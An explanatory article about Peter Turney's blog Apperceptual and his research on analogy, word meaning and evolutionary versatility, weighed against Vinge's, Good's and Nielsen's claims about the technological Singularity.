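# Peter Turney's blog Apperceptual on machine intelligence and the Singularity

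## Peter Turney, his blog, and what "the Singularity" means

Peter Turney is a Canadian researcher who has worked on machine learning, computational semantics (getting computers to handle the meaning of language) and artificial life (the study of evolution and other lifelike processes in computer programs). In the late 2000s he also wrote Apperceptual, a blog about artificial intelligence, language and the working habits of scientists. At the time, other scientists were arguing on their own blogs about the technological Singularity, a predicted point at which machines smarter than people make technological change too fast or too strange to foresee. Turney's research is relevant to that argument because he worked on how a machine could deal with meaning and wrote about long-run trends in evolution. His view of the Singularity itself is harder to establish.

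### Career

Turney earned a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Toronto in 1988, specialising in the philosophy of science. In 1989 he joined the National Research Council of Canada, the federal government's research agency, where he worked until 2014. He was also an adjunct professor at the University of Ottawa's school of electrical engineering and computer science from 2004 to 2015. He worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, from 2015 to 2017. In 2018 he joined the Ronin Institute, which offers an affiliation to scholars outside universities. He has more than a hundred publications, with over 20,000 citations.

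His papers from the Research Council years take a modest view of what computers could then do. *From Frequency to Meaning* (Turney and Pantel, 2010) begins, "Computers understand very little of the meaning of human language." Turney and Pantel wrote that this limited how people could instruct computers and how well computers could explain their own actions. The paper covers a family of methods that represent a word by numbers recording the contexts in which it occurs. They thought these methods were beginning to help. *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine* (Turney, 2008) presents a program for finding analogies. In it, Turney noted that many researchers regard analogy as the core of cognition, and he faulted the most influential earlier program for needing people to write its descriptions of the world by hand.

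Turney has studied evolution alongside this work. *Symbiosis Promotes Fitness Improvements in the Game of Life* (2019) cites his earlier papers on evolutionary trends, and in *Evolution of Spots and Stripes in Cellular Automata* (2025) he was still evolving patterns on a computer grid by mutation and selection.

### The blog

Apperceptual survives as an archive on Google Sites. Turney sorted the posts into categories, including "Language and Reality", "Analogy and Metaphor" and "Science and Scientists". The archive has posts from 4 May 2007 and 13 October 2008, and he was still adding posts to the blog in December 2008, so it ran for at least a year and a half. Searches of the archive have found no post on the Singularity, but he may have written one.

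Much of the blog is about meaning. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Turney, May 2007) discusses the view that words must get their meaning from perception or physical contact with the world, because defining symbols only by other symbols would be circular. *Context and Analogy* (Turney, October 2008) starts from a problem that had interested Turney for some years. A program that learns from past events will often predict badly if it ignores their context. Other posts are more like research notes. In *Readings in Analogy-Making*, Turney (2007) listed papers and websites, including both sides of a long dispute over how analogy relates to perception, and asked readers to send in what he had missed.

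The posts on scientific life are lighter. Turney (2008), in *How to Maximize Citations*, named seven things that get a paper cited and ranked reusability and originality above the journal's prestige. He also suggested publishing fewer negative results, because an algorithm needs many factors to be right in order to work, while a single bad one may make it fail. Nobody knows which factor was to blame, so publishing the failure may scare people off an approach that was otherwise sound. Turney was writing about papers and careers, so the passage is weak evidence of optimism about machine intelligence.

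Turney's readers were specialists, and most of those who left a record admired him. In December 2008 Daniel Tunkelang, in *Blogs I Read*, called Apperceptual "one of the highest-quality blogs I've seen in the information retrieval community". He warned that Turney did not post daily or even weekly and sometimes went more than a month without posting. In his newest entry, published the same day as Tunkelang's post, Turney set out a way to make analogy the central problem in a theory of meaning and quoted the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as saying that "all meaning comes from analogies". Turney's *Collected Quotes* page gives the source as Hofstadter's 2007 book *I Am a Strange Loop*. Tunkelang wrote that two of the blog's most popular posts were the advice on citations and a list of open problems in artificial intelligence.

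The computer scientist Daniel Lemire had already picked up that list. In *21 open problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he wrote that he knew of no other like it and that it might be an important contribution. Lemire also saw one of Turney's 2008 papers, which treated analogies, synonyms, antonyms and associations by a single method, as an example of more data beating better algorithms. *learning by analogy* (2008), on Tunkelang's blog, replied that the paper's merit was that it turned several problems into one.

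This is good evidence that people in the field took the blog seriously, but weaker evidence that it had a wide audience, because it comes from a small circle. Tunkelang wrote his recommendation after a comment from Lemire, and Turney thanks Lemire at the end of the citations post.

Turney had suggested that symbols might get their meaning from correlations among the relations between symbols. In *Symbol Grounding and Proportional Analogy*, Stephen Downes replied that this works no better than treating words as pictures of things. He used W. V. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean the rabbit, some part of it, or a brief stage in its life, and the scene alone doesn't show which. Downes thought that appealing to relations between relations leaves just as many interpretations open. The dispute is about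 what a machine would have to do before its words meant anything, rather than when machines will overtake people.

### Three claims in one word

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the forecasting argument its usual form. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He added that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called the event a singularity because our existing models of the world would stop working at that point.

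Three separate claims sit inside that forecast, and people often run them together.

One claim is that people will build human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks a person can do. Someone can believe this and still expect it to take two centuries, or expect the machine to stay at roughly human ability. Vinge, however, had little doubt that if machines could equal people, more intelligent ones would follow soon. He observed that most of the controversy up to then was about whether machines could equal people at all.

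Another is that such machines will improve themselves. The British mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965, in a passage that Vinge quotes. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This process is now called recursive self-improvement.

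Good's argument starts with a machine that is already better than everyone at everything, whereas a machine at human level is only as good a designer as the people who built it. An explosion that starts at human level requires assuming that each improvement helps with the next by more than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the timing, but that doesn't affect his reasoning about what would follow.

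The last claim is accelerating change, the idea that the rate of technological or evolutionary change rises over time. This use of the word is older than the others. Vinge cites a conversation from the 1950s, reported by Stanislaw Ulam, in which John von Neumann spoke of ever faster technological progress heading towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge noticed that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, without the superhuman minds that Vinge considered the essence of the Singularity.

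The writer most associated with acceleration is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029, mostly by extending trends in computer hardware and assuming that the understanding needed for the software also grows exponentially. Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, says the book puts the Singularity around 2045. Kurzweil thus left about sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity, while Vinge expected the Singularity to follow very soon after human-level AI.

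Faster hardware does not automatically produce a better mind, either. Vinge called a human-like mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity" and used "strong superhumanity" for something different in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running very fast would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. Most speculation assumed the weak kind, but he thought the strong kind was the better guide to life after the Singularity.

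By the September 2014 version of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, the general definition had settled on superintelligence, and proponents typically added an intelligence explosion. The definition no longer included acceleration, though people still relied heavily on it when arguing about when the Singularity would happen.

### How firm was the thirty-year forecast?

Vinge knew that people would be suspicious. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years making such claims about the next thirty years. Vinge therefore gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years of his opening statement ran out in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

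He based the forecast largely on hardware, which was a shaky basis given the range of estimates in his own essay. He describes a 1992 workshop where most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. One minority thought the largest machines of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could make the shortfall as large as a factor of ten billion. Those two estimates differ by a factor of ten million. If computing power doubles every two years, closing a gap that size takes about 46 years, longer than the period the forecast covered.

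Vinge accepted that if the high estimate was correct, the Singularity might never happen. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. The result would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. In this scenario, acceleration stops because machines never become good enough to take over their own design. This links two of the claims as cause and effect, but only in one direction, since technology can speed up for decades with people doing all the designing.

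### Putting numbers on the steps

In January 2011 the physicist Michael Nielsen tried to work out what someone could sensibly believe about all this. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, split Vinge's story into steps. Step A is a computer of at least human intelligence within a hundred years. Step B is that such computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence. Step C is a transformation that leaves the world unrecognisable. If C can happen only after B, and B only after A, then

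p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B).

Suppose two people have different hunches. The first is confident that AI is coming and gives step A a probability of 0.9, but gives only 0.2 to sustained self-improvement and 0.5 to world-changing consequences. The product is 0.09, or 9 percent. The second gives only 0.2 to anyone building a human-level machine this century, but thinks such a machine would almost certainly improve itself (0.9) and remake the world (0.9). The product is about 16 percent, so the AI sceptic gives the Singularity nearly twice the probability that the AI believer does.

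The formula has no separate term for accelerating change. If the first person becomes convinced that technology is speeding up, and therefore treats human-level machines as certain, the answer rises only from 9 percent to 10 percent.

Nielsen argued for ranges of probabilities rather than particular values, because nobody understood brains or intelligence well enough to be very sure either way. He also reminded readers that people judge their own certainty badly. In a 1960 experiment, subjects who said they were completely sure they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time. He allowed probabilities of 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two steps and 0.2 to 0.9 for the last, which gives a combined probability of 0.2 percent to just over 70 percent. He considered both ends extreme and suggested roughly 1 to 50 percent for a moderate person, high enough to count as a serious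 possibility.

The upper figures depend on judgement, as Nielsen would have agreed. The lower ones also depend on how he divided the events into steps. If no step may go below 0.1 or 0.2, three steps can never multiply to less than 0.2 percent. If the same events were divided into six steps with a floor of 0.1 each, the minimum would drop to one in a million. Nielsen's chain also errs in the other direction, because it leaves out other routes to superhuman intelligence. Vinge thought it might also come from computer networks, from close links between people and computers, or from improvements to the human brain. Any chance of these should be added to Nielsen's total.

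The separation of steps is more convincing than the totals, and people did hold mixed positions of this sort. Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just read Kurzweil's book, granted that superintelligent machines might exist in a hundred years. He thought this less likely than his fellow enthusiasts did, and he did not think the possibility excused anyone from worrying about war, poverty or climate change in the meantime.

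## What a machine would need to reach human level

The first step in Nielsen's chain is a computer at least as intelligent as a person. Turney's writing from 2001 to 2008 is relevant to that step, though he usually wrote about particular abilities, such as answering analogy questions, rather than intelligence as a whole.

### The list of open problems

In December 2007 Turney posted a list of 21 important open problems in artificial intelligence. No copy of the post has been found, so it is unknown how he chose the problems or whether he grouped them. Lemire named three of the 21 in his response: learning chess, self-reference in software, and approximate queries in databases.

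The closest thing Lemire knew of in his own field, databases, was the Lowell report, which he thought fell short of giving true open problems. He knew of nothing similar in AI, but there was at least one forerunner, a 1988 speech in which the computer scientist Raj Reddy set the field several challenges. They included a translating telephone, a car that avoids accidents and a world-champion chess machine. AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, part of a long-running Stanford study, describes the speech and counts all three challenges as fully or largely solved.

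Lemire was surprised to see chess on the list when Go was missing, because IBM's Deep Blue already played chess at a very high level and no program did the same at Go. James Tauber (2008), in *Turing Chess*, recalled a conversation with David Doshay, who had just given a talk on computer Go. Doshay said that many researchers were moving to Go because chess was a solved problem. Tauber asked whether anyone was still trying to make chess programs play more like people, and Doshay knew of nobody.

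The word "learning" may explain Turney's choice. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching huge numbers of positions, and its engineers and their grandmaster advisers supplied most of its chess knowledge. In 2007 no program had reached that level by learning from the rules alone, so the problem was still open if that was what Turney meant. DeepMind solved it in 2017 with AlphaZero, which knew only the rules, trained by playing against itself, and within a day could beat the strongest conventional chess program. AlphaZero mastered Go, the problem Lemire had wanted instead, in the same way.

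The other two entries are harder to judge. Lemire took self-reference to be about consciousness, which he called the deepest mystery of all. Some people expected computers to become conscious as they grew larger and more connected, to which he answered "Maybe." Researchers still disagree about that in 2026, and Turney may have meant something narrower, such as programs that can reason about their own code. On approximate queries, Lemire wanted databases to give people exactly what they need, as a human assistant would, only faster. He expected the solution to involve storing data in approximate form. Much of what he asked for now exists, since commercial databases offer fast approximate counts and language models can turn a loosely worded question into a formal query.

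### The case for analogy

Turney himself suggested that machines lacked the ability to make analogies. His post of 24 December 2008, which quotes Hofstadter, was titled *Beyond Proportional Analogy*, according to SmartData Collective, a website that republished Tunkelang's recommendation of the blog. The archive's index of posts on analogy does not include it, but Turney had set out much of his reasoning that autumn.

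Turney starts from a distinction between two kinds of similarity, which he took from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. Attributional similarity holds between things with similar properties, such as a dog and a wolf. Relational similarity holds between pairs whose members are related in a similar way, such as dog and bark, and cat and meow. In the notation of logic, an attribute takes one argument, as in large(X), while a relation takes at least two.

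In his post on context, Turney argued that relations give more reliable predictions than attributes do. He had learned this from work on gas turbine engines. His team wanted software that could use an engine's temperatures and pressures to sort the engine into one of eight classes, one healthy and seven faulty. To make the task realistic, they trained the software on readings from one kind of weather, cold or warm, and tested it on readings from the other. The sensor readings alone did not give accurate answers. The software also had to account for the weather, because the diagnosis depended on how the engine's temperature related to the conditions around it.

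Turney thought human vision does something similar. The light reflected by a red car has a different spectrum in the morning than in the evening, but people see the same red because the visual system adjusts for the lighting. On this account, red is a relation between the car and the light, though it looks like a property of the car. He believed people constantly use context and analogy without noticing, and so imagine they can usually do without them. He called this illusion "a major barrier to progress in AI research".

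The turbine example is good evidence that a machine needs context but weaker evidence that it needs analogy. An engineer could use arithmetic to correct each reading for the outside temperature without comparing one pair of things with another. Turney's step from context to analogy depends on counting any use of a relation as analogical reasoning, which is a broad definition.

Hofstadter took a still broader view of analogy. In *Presidential Lectures*, he objected to treating analogy-making as a special variety of reasoning, because he thought this badly understated its place in thought. Turney said in a comment on *learning by analogy* that he had "an ambitious vision" of showing that all meaning comes from analogies, but that his own paper was only a small step towards it.

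### One analogy question, step by step

The paper was Turney's *A Uniform Approach to Analogies, Synonyms, Antonyms, and Associations* (2008). Its main test was a set of 374 multiple-choice analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The idea of using statistics to answer such questions came from the computer scientist Michael Littman in 2001, as Turney recalled in *Analogy perception applied to seven tests of word comprehension* (2011).

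One of the questions is which pair is most like mason:stone, and the choices are teacher:chalk, carpenter:wood, soldier:gun, photograph:camera and book:word. The answer is carpenter:wood, because both pairs join a craftsman to a material. Turney's program, PairClass, used about 50 billion words of text from web pages, without a dictionary or a list of relations.

For each pair, PairClass searches this text for short phrases that contain both words, in either order and in singular or plural, with at most three words between them. One such phrase is "the mason cut the stone with". The program then replaces the pair with X and Y, and either keeps each remaining word or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any word. The four remaining words here yield 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns. One of them is "* X cut * Y *", where each asterisk is a wildcard. Carpenters cut wood, so the pair carpenter:wood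 produces that pattern too.

Most patterns occur with too few pairs to be useful for comparison, so PairClass ranks the patterns by how many pairs produce them and keeps only the highest-ranked. It keeps 20 times as many patterns as there are pairs in the test, which comes to 44,880 for the 2,244 pairs in the SAT questions. It then represents each pair as a vector of 44,880 numbers, one for each pattern. If f phrases for mason:stone match a pattern, the number is log(f + 1). PairClass scales all the vectors to the same length so that common pairs do not outweigh rare ones.

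In the last step, PairClass classifies the pairs with a support vector machine, a standard method that learns from labelled examples to separate one class from another. The only example of the right class is mason:stone. For a wrong example, the program takes a random pair from another question, such as tutor:pupil. It then estimates the probability that each of the five choices belongs with mason:stone. Because two examples are very few to learn from, it repeats the process ten times with different wrong examples, averages the probabilities and picks the choice with the highest average.

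PairClass got 52.1 percent of the SAT questions right, or about 195 of the 374. The average senior high school student got 57 percent. Turney also turned three other tasks into questions about pairs of words. For instance, he tested whether two words are synonyms by asking whether the pair is like levied:imposed.

| Test | PairClass | Guessing | Best earlier program | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
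| SAT analogies (374 questions) | 52.1% | 20% | 56.1% | 57% |
| Synonyms from an English test for foreign students (80 questions) | 76.2% | 25% | 97.5% | 64.5% |
| Synonym or antonym (136 pairs) | 75.0% | 65.4% | none | unknown |
| Similar, associated or both (144 pairs) | 77.1% | 33.3% | none | unknown |

On tasks that earlier programs had attempted, PairClass did not beat the best of them. Turney claimed that it had handled four tasks without any adjustment, whereas each earlier program specialised in one. He thought writing a new program for every aspect of meaning was a very inefficient way to do research.

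The best earlier score on the SAT questions was also his. He presented that method in a talk called *Human-Level Performance on Word Analogy Questions by Latent Relational Analysis*. The title is fair, since the method scored 56 percent and students scored 57 percent. But "human-level" refers only to one kind of exam question, and the students could also write an essay or plan a trip. They had also needed far less text. Someone who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute would take more than 4,500 years to read 50 billion words.

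GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had not built for analogies, beat that score in 2020. It answered 65 percent of the same 374 questions correctly after seeing a few examples.

A four-word question also leaves out much of what people do with analogies. When physicists compared the atom to the solar system, they had to work out that the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electrons to the planets. In an exam question, that matching is already done. Turney thought large analogies differed from small ones mostly in complexity, since a large analogy consists of many small ones, and he expected progress on the small ones to carry over. His Latent Relation Mapping Engine, from December 2008, was an attempt to automate the matching. He reported human-level performance on twenty problems, which is encouraging, though the test was very small.

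### Does a machine need a body?

PairClass learned about masons from text alone. Seven years earlier, Turney had started an argument with Robert French, a cognitive scientist, over whether text can stand in for experience in general. They were arguing about the Turing Test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An examiner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms, and the machine counts as intelligent if the examiner cannot tell them apart better than by guessing.

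French thought the Turing Test was too demanding. He compared it to a "Seagull test" for flight, which *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) describes. To pass, a thing must fly so much like a seagull that nobody watching a radar screen could tell them apart. Helicopters, bats and beetles all fly, but they fail the test. Similarly, a machine might be intelligent and still fail the Turing Test because its intelligence was not humanlike.

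French also argued that machines would fail because a computer that had not experienced the world as people do could not give human answers to what he called subcognitive questions. These draw on the associations people form over a lifetime without noticing. For example, an examiner could ask how good "Flugly" is as the name of a glamorous Hollywood actress, of an accountant in a W. C. Fields film, or of a child's teddy bear. French expected most people to find it awful for the actress, good for the accountant and perfectly appropriate for the bear, partly because it calls up words like "fluffy" and "cuddly".

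In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) agreed with French that the Turing Test was too strong, and said it would be "much more exciting" to create a machine whose intelligence was unlike ours. But he disagreed with French's argument, because he thought a machine with no body could answer French's questions by using the traces that people's associations leave in what they write.

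Turney measured how strongly a word goes with a candidate by counting web pages. He used the search engine AltaVista, which then covered about 350 million English pages, to count the pages where the two appeared within ten words of each other, and divided that by the number of pages containing the candidate. He had designed the method to find synonyms, and it got 59 of the 80 synonym questions right, only two fewer than PairClass did in 2008.

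Since people judge an odd name by the names it resembles, Turney searched for any capitalised word beginning with "Flu". He did a similar count for another of French's questions, which asks how good various objects would be as musical instruments. He then rescaled each set of results to run from 1 to 10.

| Question | Pages with a match | Pages for comparison | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flugly" for an actress | 1 | 12,216 | 1 |
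| "Flugly" for an accountant | 4 | 21,682 | 2 |
| "Flugly" for a teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 10 |
| Banana peels as instruments | 1 | 2,998 | 1 |
| Radios as instruments | 1,253 | 1,006,207 | 4 |
| Coconut shells as instruments | 5 | 1,880 | 10 |

The order for "Flugly" matches French's own. Turney's colleagues found the answers human-like, and according to Turney, French seemed to agree.

The ratings rest on less evidence than they appear to. The scale always gives 1 to the lowest of three items and 10 to the highest, so most of the information is in the order. Three items can be ordered in six ways, so a program that guessed would get both sets right one time in 36. Some of the counts are also tiny. The actress's score came from a single page, which Turney checked and found to describe a milk advertisement, with the word "Fluid" near "actress". In another set of questions, about smells,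 newly cut grass got a perfect 10 because of one page. A wet bath towel and a hospital corridor each got a 5 because the search found nothing either way.

Turney turned each question into a search by hand, assuming that an ordinary reasoning program could do that part. His colleagues pointed out that his unconscious associations might have guided his choices. He had tried to guard against this by fixing each search in advance and allowing himself only one attempt, but admitted that this might not have worked completely. Others objected that a computer with access to the whole web is not really disembodied. Turney, who described himself as an avid reader, replied that reading is no substitute for having a body.

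French had said that no such computer could do this, so even rough counterexamples like Turney's results were enough to put his claim in serious doubt. They did not show that a machine could get through a whole Turing Test, where the examiner can follow up on any answer. Stronger evidence against French's claim came in 2025, when the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute versions of the test. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, examiners took it for the human 73 percent of the time. GPT-4.5 did this without a body or a childhood, although five minutes is short and French had specified a rigorous test.

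The results also did not show that a machine would understand its own answers. In his 2007 post on symbol grounding, Turney distinguished two views. One is that a computer without senses might pass the Turing Test, but its words would mean nothing to it. The stronger view is that such a computer could never pass. His experiment is evidence against the stronger view but does not bear on the weaker one. By then he claimed only that "at least some" of French's questions could be answered from text, and he had not decided whether words must get their meaning from perception. He wondered whether a word like "red" might need perception while others did not.

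### Ideas that have to wait

PairClass needed a huge body of text because two given words seldom appear close together, and Turney expected the resources needed to store and search it to matter less as hardware improved. He had written about hardware more generally that February, in his advice on citations, using the example of LDPC codes, which correct errors in transmitted data. Their inventor published them in 1963, but the computers of the day were too weak to make them practical, and researchers ignored them for thirty years. Interest revived only after the 1993 invention of turbo codes, which turned out to be similar and came close to the theoretical limit of performance.

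In the same post, he worries that one failure can discredit a whole approach. This is an example of the credit assignment problem. When a long chain of steps leads to success, a researcher can give every step some of the credit, but there is no similarly easy way to divide the blame for a failure. A success also shows other people that the thing can be done, which gives them a reason to keep trying.

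Turney made these remarks about research in general and drew no forecast about AI from them. His practical advice was to work on ideas that other people can use now. The LDPC story shows that an idea neglected for thirty years isn't necessarily bad, but LDPC codes did eventually work, and in 1963 nobody could have told them apart from ideas that never would work.

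## Accelerating change, self-improvement and the Singularity

No post by Turney on the Singularity, self-improving machines or AI risk has turned up, so his papers on evolution are the closest he comes to a statement on accelerating change. The two main ones date from 2000, before the blog, and 2018, after it. In the first, he built a computer model in which evolution speeds up. In the second, he asked what evolution needs to keep producing new kinds of things.

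### Can evolution have a direction?

Biologists disagree about whether evolution has any long-run trend. Natural selection adapts organisms to their local environments, which favour different traits. A primate's environment may favour complexity, while most parasites do better by becoming simpler. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that life has become more complex on average only because it began near the minimum. He compared evolution to a drunkard staggering about beside a wall, who tends to end up further from it even though nothing pushes him away.

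In *A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility* (2000), Turney set out to show that local selection can produce a global trend. He proposed a trend in evolutionary versatility, "the number of independent dimensions along which variation can occur in evolution". If a single gene sets both the length of a bird's legs and the colour of its feathers, those two traits count as one dimension, because evolution cannot change one without the other.

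Versatility is close to evolvability, the capacity to evolve, which was the subject of a 1999 workshop paper that Turney lists on his page *Open-ended Evolution*. But the two can conflict. If a sixth finger were useful to people, a mutation that added one to both hands at once would be better than two separate mutations. Linking the hands makes useful change easier but leaves fewer independent dimensions.

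### How the model works

Each organism in the model is a string of bits. The first ten bits encode its mutation rate, a fraction between 0 and 1, and any remaining bits are its traits. The population has 2,000 organisms, which all start with a random mutation rate and no traits.

An organism's fitness is the number of its trait bits that match a target, which is another random string. If the traits are 1011 and the target is 1001, the fitness is 3. Each bit is scored separately, so each is an independent dimension. The organism's versatility is its number of trait bits, which is 4 in this example.

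Organisms are born one at a time. For each birth, the program samples 400 organisms and picks the two fittest as parents. It joins the first part of the mother's string to the last part of the father's, cutting both at the same point, so the child starts out as long as its father. The program then mutates the child at the rate encoded in the child's own first ten bits. Each bit flips with that probability, and the string changes length by one bit at the end with the same probability, with gains and losses equally likely. The child replaces the least fit organism in the population if it is fitter than that organism. Whenever a child is longer than the target, the program adds a random bit to the target.

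An era ends after every 100 births, and each bit of the target then flips with a probability of 20 percent. Some of the organisms' bits that had matched the target no longer do, and the program scores every organism again.

Turney first averaged the results of 100 runs of 1,000 births each. Fitness dropped at the start of each era but rose overall, and the strings grew steadily longer. He then did ten runs of ten million births each, and the growth continued. The average mutation rate fell quickly from 0.5 and then hovered between 0.03 and 0.05.

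The strings grow because an extra bit has an even chance of matching the target, and a mismatched bit doesn't reduce fitness. Longer organisms therefore tend to be fitter, which Turney acknowledged is a result of his design. The lack of a penalty for extra bits is a generous assumption, since a real organ uses food and a real machine part costs money and can fail.

Someone who agreed with Gould could also point out that every organism in the model starts at a wall, the minimum length, so the strings would get longer on average even if their lengths changed at random. Turney's best evidence against this comes from runs in which he varied how many organisms competed to become parents. Versatility kept growing only when more than about 200 competed, and fitness continued to rise with still more competition, whereas random drift would not need competition. A run with no selection would have tested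 this more directly, but it was not among his eight experiments.

### Why the environment has to keep changing

When Turney kept the target fixed, evolution stopped. In all ten runs the mutation rate fell to zero in every member of the population, so the strings could no longer grow. This took 37,100 births in the shortest run and 349,000 in the longest.

This happens because most mutations are harmful once a population is well adapted. If nearly all of an organism's bits match the target, flipping almost any bit will break a match. Children with low mutation rates keep more of their parents' matching bits, so selection lowers the rate. Mutation is useful when the target moves, because some bits that used to be right are now wrong and a population that cannot change becomes less fit.

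The target had to change fast enough to keep evolution going. When it changed by 8 percent every 100 births, four runs in ten were still evolving after a million births, and at 10 percent, nine in ten were. Turney also tried longer eras and found that if the target changed by 20 percent each time, an era could last no more than about 200 births. Both limits equal a rate of about one in every thousand target bits per birth. The model was much less sensitive to settings that did not affect the target, such as population size.

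Turney's model may need a changing environment partly because of how he set up mutation. One number controls both how often bits flip and how often the string gains a bit, so a population cannot stop the harmful flips without also giving up growth. With two separate rates, the strings might keep growing even if the existing target bits never changed, because the target gets longer as they do. Turney claimed only that unbounded versatility requires a changing target "in this model".

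### What speeds up

The result most relevant to the Singularity debate is that the gain in fitness from the start of an era to its end grew over time, although every era had the same number of births. Turney concluded that increasing versatility leads to an accelerating pace of evolution.

For example, suppose an organism has 100 trait bits, 55 of which match the target. When a fifth of the target flips, the organism loses 11 matches and gains 9 by chance, so its fitness falls by 2. The fitness of an organism with 1,000 trait bits and 550 matches falls by 20. If populations of both kinds recover their losses before the next change, the second gains ten times as much fitness in the same 100 births. It has more fitness to regain, but it also has ten times as many mismatched bits that a mutation could correct.

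Much of the acceleration is therefore recovery of lost fitness. The model's rules also limit the rate of lasting progress. A child is at most one bit longer than its father, so after a million births no organism can have more than a million trait bits or a fitness above a million. Over a long run, lasting gains can average no more than 100 per era. If the gain within each era keeps growing beyond that, the excess is fitness that the population lost at the last change and then regained. Organisms in the model get faster at adjusting to new conditions, but their fitness cannot keep rising at an ever faster rate.

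"Unbounded" is also a weaker word than it sounds, since it means only that versatility has no ceiling. Turney conjectured that average versatility would go to infinity if the number of births did, and he noted that no finite run could prove this. Nothing in the model becomes infinite, or even unusual, on a particular date.

Turney believed that real evolution has sped up, though he said the model could not prove it. He proposed looking for evidence in the fossil record. If evolution has sped up, life should have recovered more quickly from later catastrophes, such as mass extinctions and ice ages, than from earlier ones, and the average lifetime of a species should have become shorter.

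Turney preferred these tests to counting innovations, which he thought could mislead. We have better records of the recent past, so recent innovations look more numerous. A larger population may produce more innovations even if each individual is no more inventive. And someone has to decide which innovations are important enough to count. He was writing about biology, but the same problems affect any timeline of inventions offered as proof of accelerating technology.

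### Why three conditions are not enough

Turney returned to the subject at a 2018 workshop in Tokyo, giving "Apperceptual" as his affiliation. In *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (Turney, 2018), he treated natural selection as a class of algorithms for finding creative solutions to hard problems. He wanted to know what would make such an algorithm open-ended, so that it kept producing new solutions. Existing simulations fell short of this because, he wrote, running them for longer eventually brought diminishing returns.

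The usual conditions for natural selection are variation (individuals differ), heredity (offspring resemble their parents) and selection (some individuals leave more offspring than others). Turney agreed that these are enough for a limited kind of evolution. But the standard version, which he took from the philosopher Robert Brandon, assumes a fixed arrangement of individuals within a species, so it cannot explain the change from single cells to animals, in which cells that had been individuals became parts of a larger one.

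Turney therefore described evolution in terms of "holons", a word the writer Arthur Koestler coined for anything that is both a whole and a part. A cell is a holon, and so is a company or a machine. Turney proposed five conditions:

- **Reproduction.** A new holon comes from one parent or from several similar ones.
- **Fission and fusion.** A holon can split into its parts, or several holons can join and become parts of a new one.
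- **Differential fitness.** Inherited differences affect how many offspring a holon leaves.
- **Cooperation.** New mechanisms keep appearing that make the parts give up some of their own reproductive success for the good of the whole.
- **Heritable variation.** Holons can pass on changes to their traits and parts, and also changes to the ways they reproduce, join and cooperate.

Mitochondria, which supply energy to the cells of animals and plants, are an example of fusion. They were free-living microbes until other cells took them in. Some of their genes later moved into the host's genome, which made it hard for the two to separate. Cancer shows why cooperation needs enforcing. A cancerous cell leaves more descendants than its neighbours for a while, but it can kill the body they all depend on.

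Turney checked his conditions against seven major transitions in biology, the origin of language, and seven transitions in human culture. He took the cultural ones from the sociologists Patrick Nolan and Gerhard Lenski, who classify societies by the technology they use to subsist. In most of these transitions, fusion means that societies became larger. Cooperation comes from specialised work, because a toolmaker who grows no food has to rely on farmers. Before 1760, for instance, an English family could make cloth at home with a spinning wheel and a loom. Steam-powered factories made cloth far more efficiently, but they depended on a much larger organisation that included coal mines, ironworks and engine builders.

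The conditions fit all fifteen cases, but that test is fairly easy to pass. "Fusion" covers a cell absorbing a microbe, farmers coming to depend on their crops, and a cloth industry that needs coal. A term that broad will fit almost any increase in complexity. Turney also looked only at transitions that happened, not at cases where all five conditions held but no transition followed. He suggested a better test himself, which was to build a simulation that met all five conditions and see whether it could reproduce a known transition. He knew of no such simulation. He later simulated one kind of fusion in his paper on symbiosis in the Game of Life.

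Turney was looking for conditions that make a transition possible, and he said they need not make it likely, so they cannot be used to predict when the next one will come. However, the dates he gives for the cultural transitions allow a rough check on whether they have been coming faster.

| Transition | Approximate date | Years since the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Farming and herding | 10,000 to 8000 BC | |
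| Copper and bronze | 4000 BC | at least 4,000 |
| The plough | 3000 BC | 1,000 |
| Iron | 1200 BC | 1,800 |
| Fossil fuels | AD 1800 | 3,000 |
| Information technology | AD 2002 | 200 |

The last date is the year when, by one estimate, the world's digital storage overtook its analogue storage. The final gap is by far the shortest, but the gaps before it had been getting longer for thousands of years. This looks more like a sudden jump after 1800 than a steady acceleration, and the jump depends on counting information technology as being as important as farming or iron. Turney had warned about this kind of judgement of recent innovations in 2000. He does not use the list to argue that history is accelerating.

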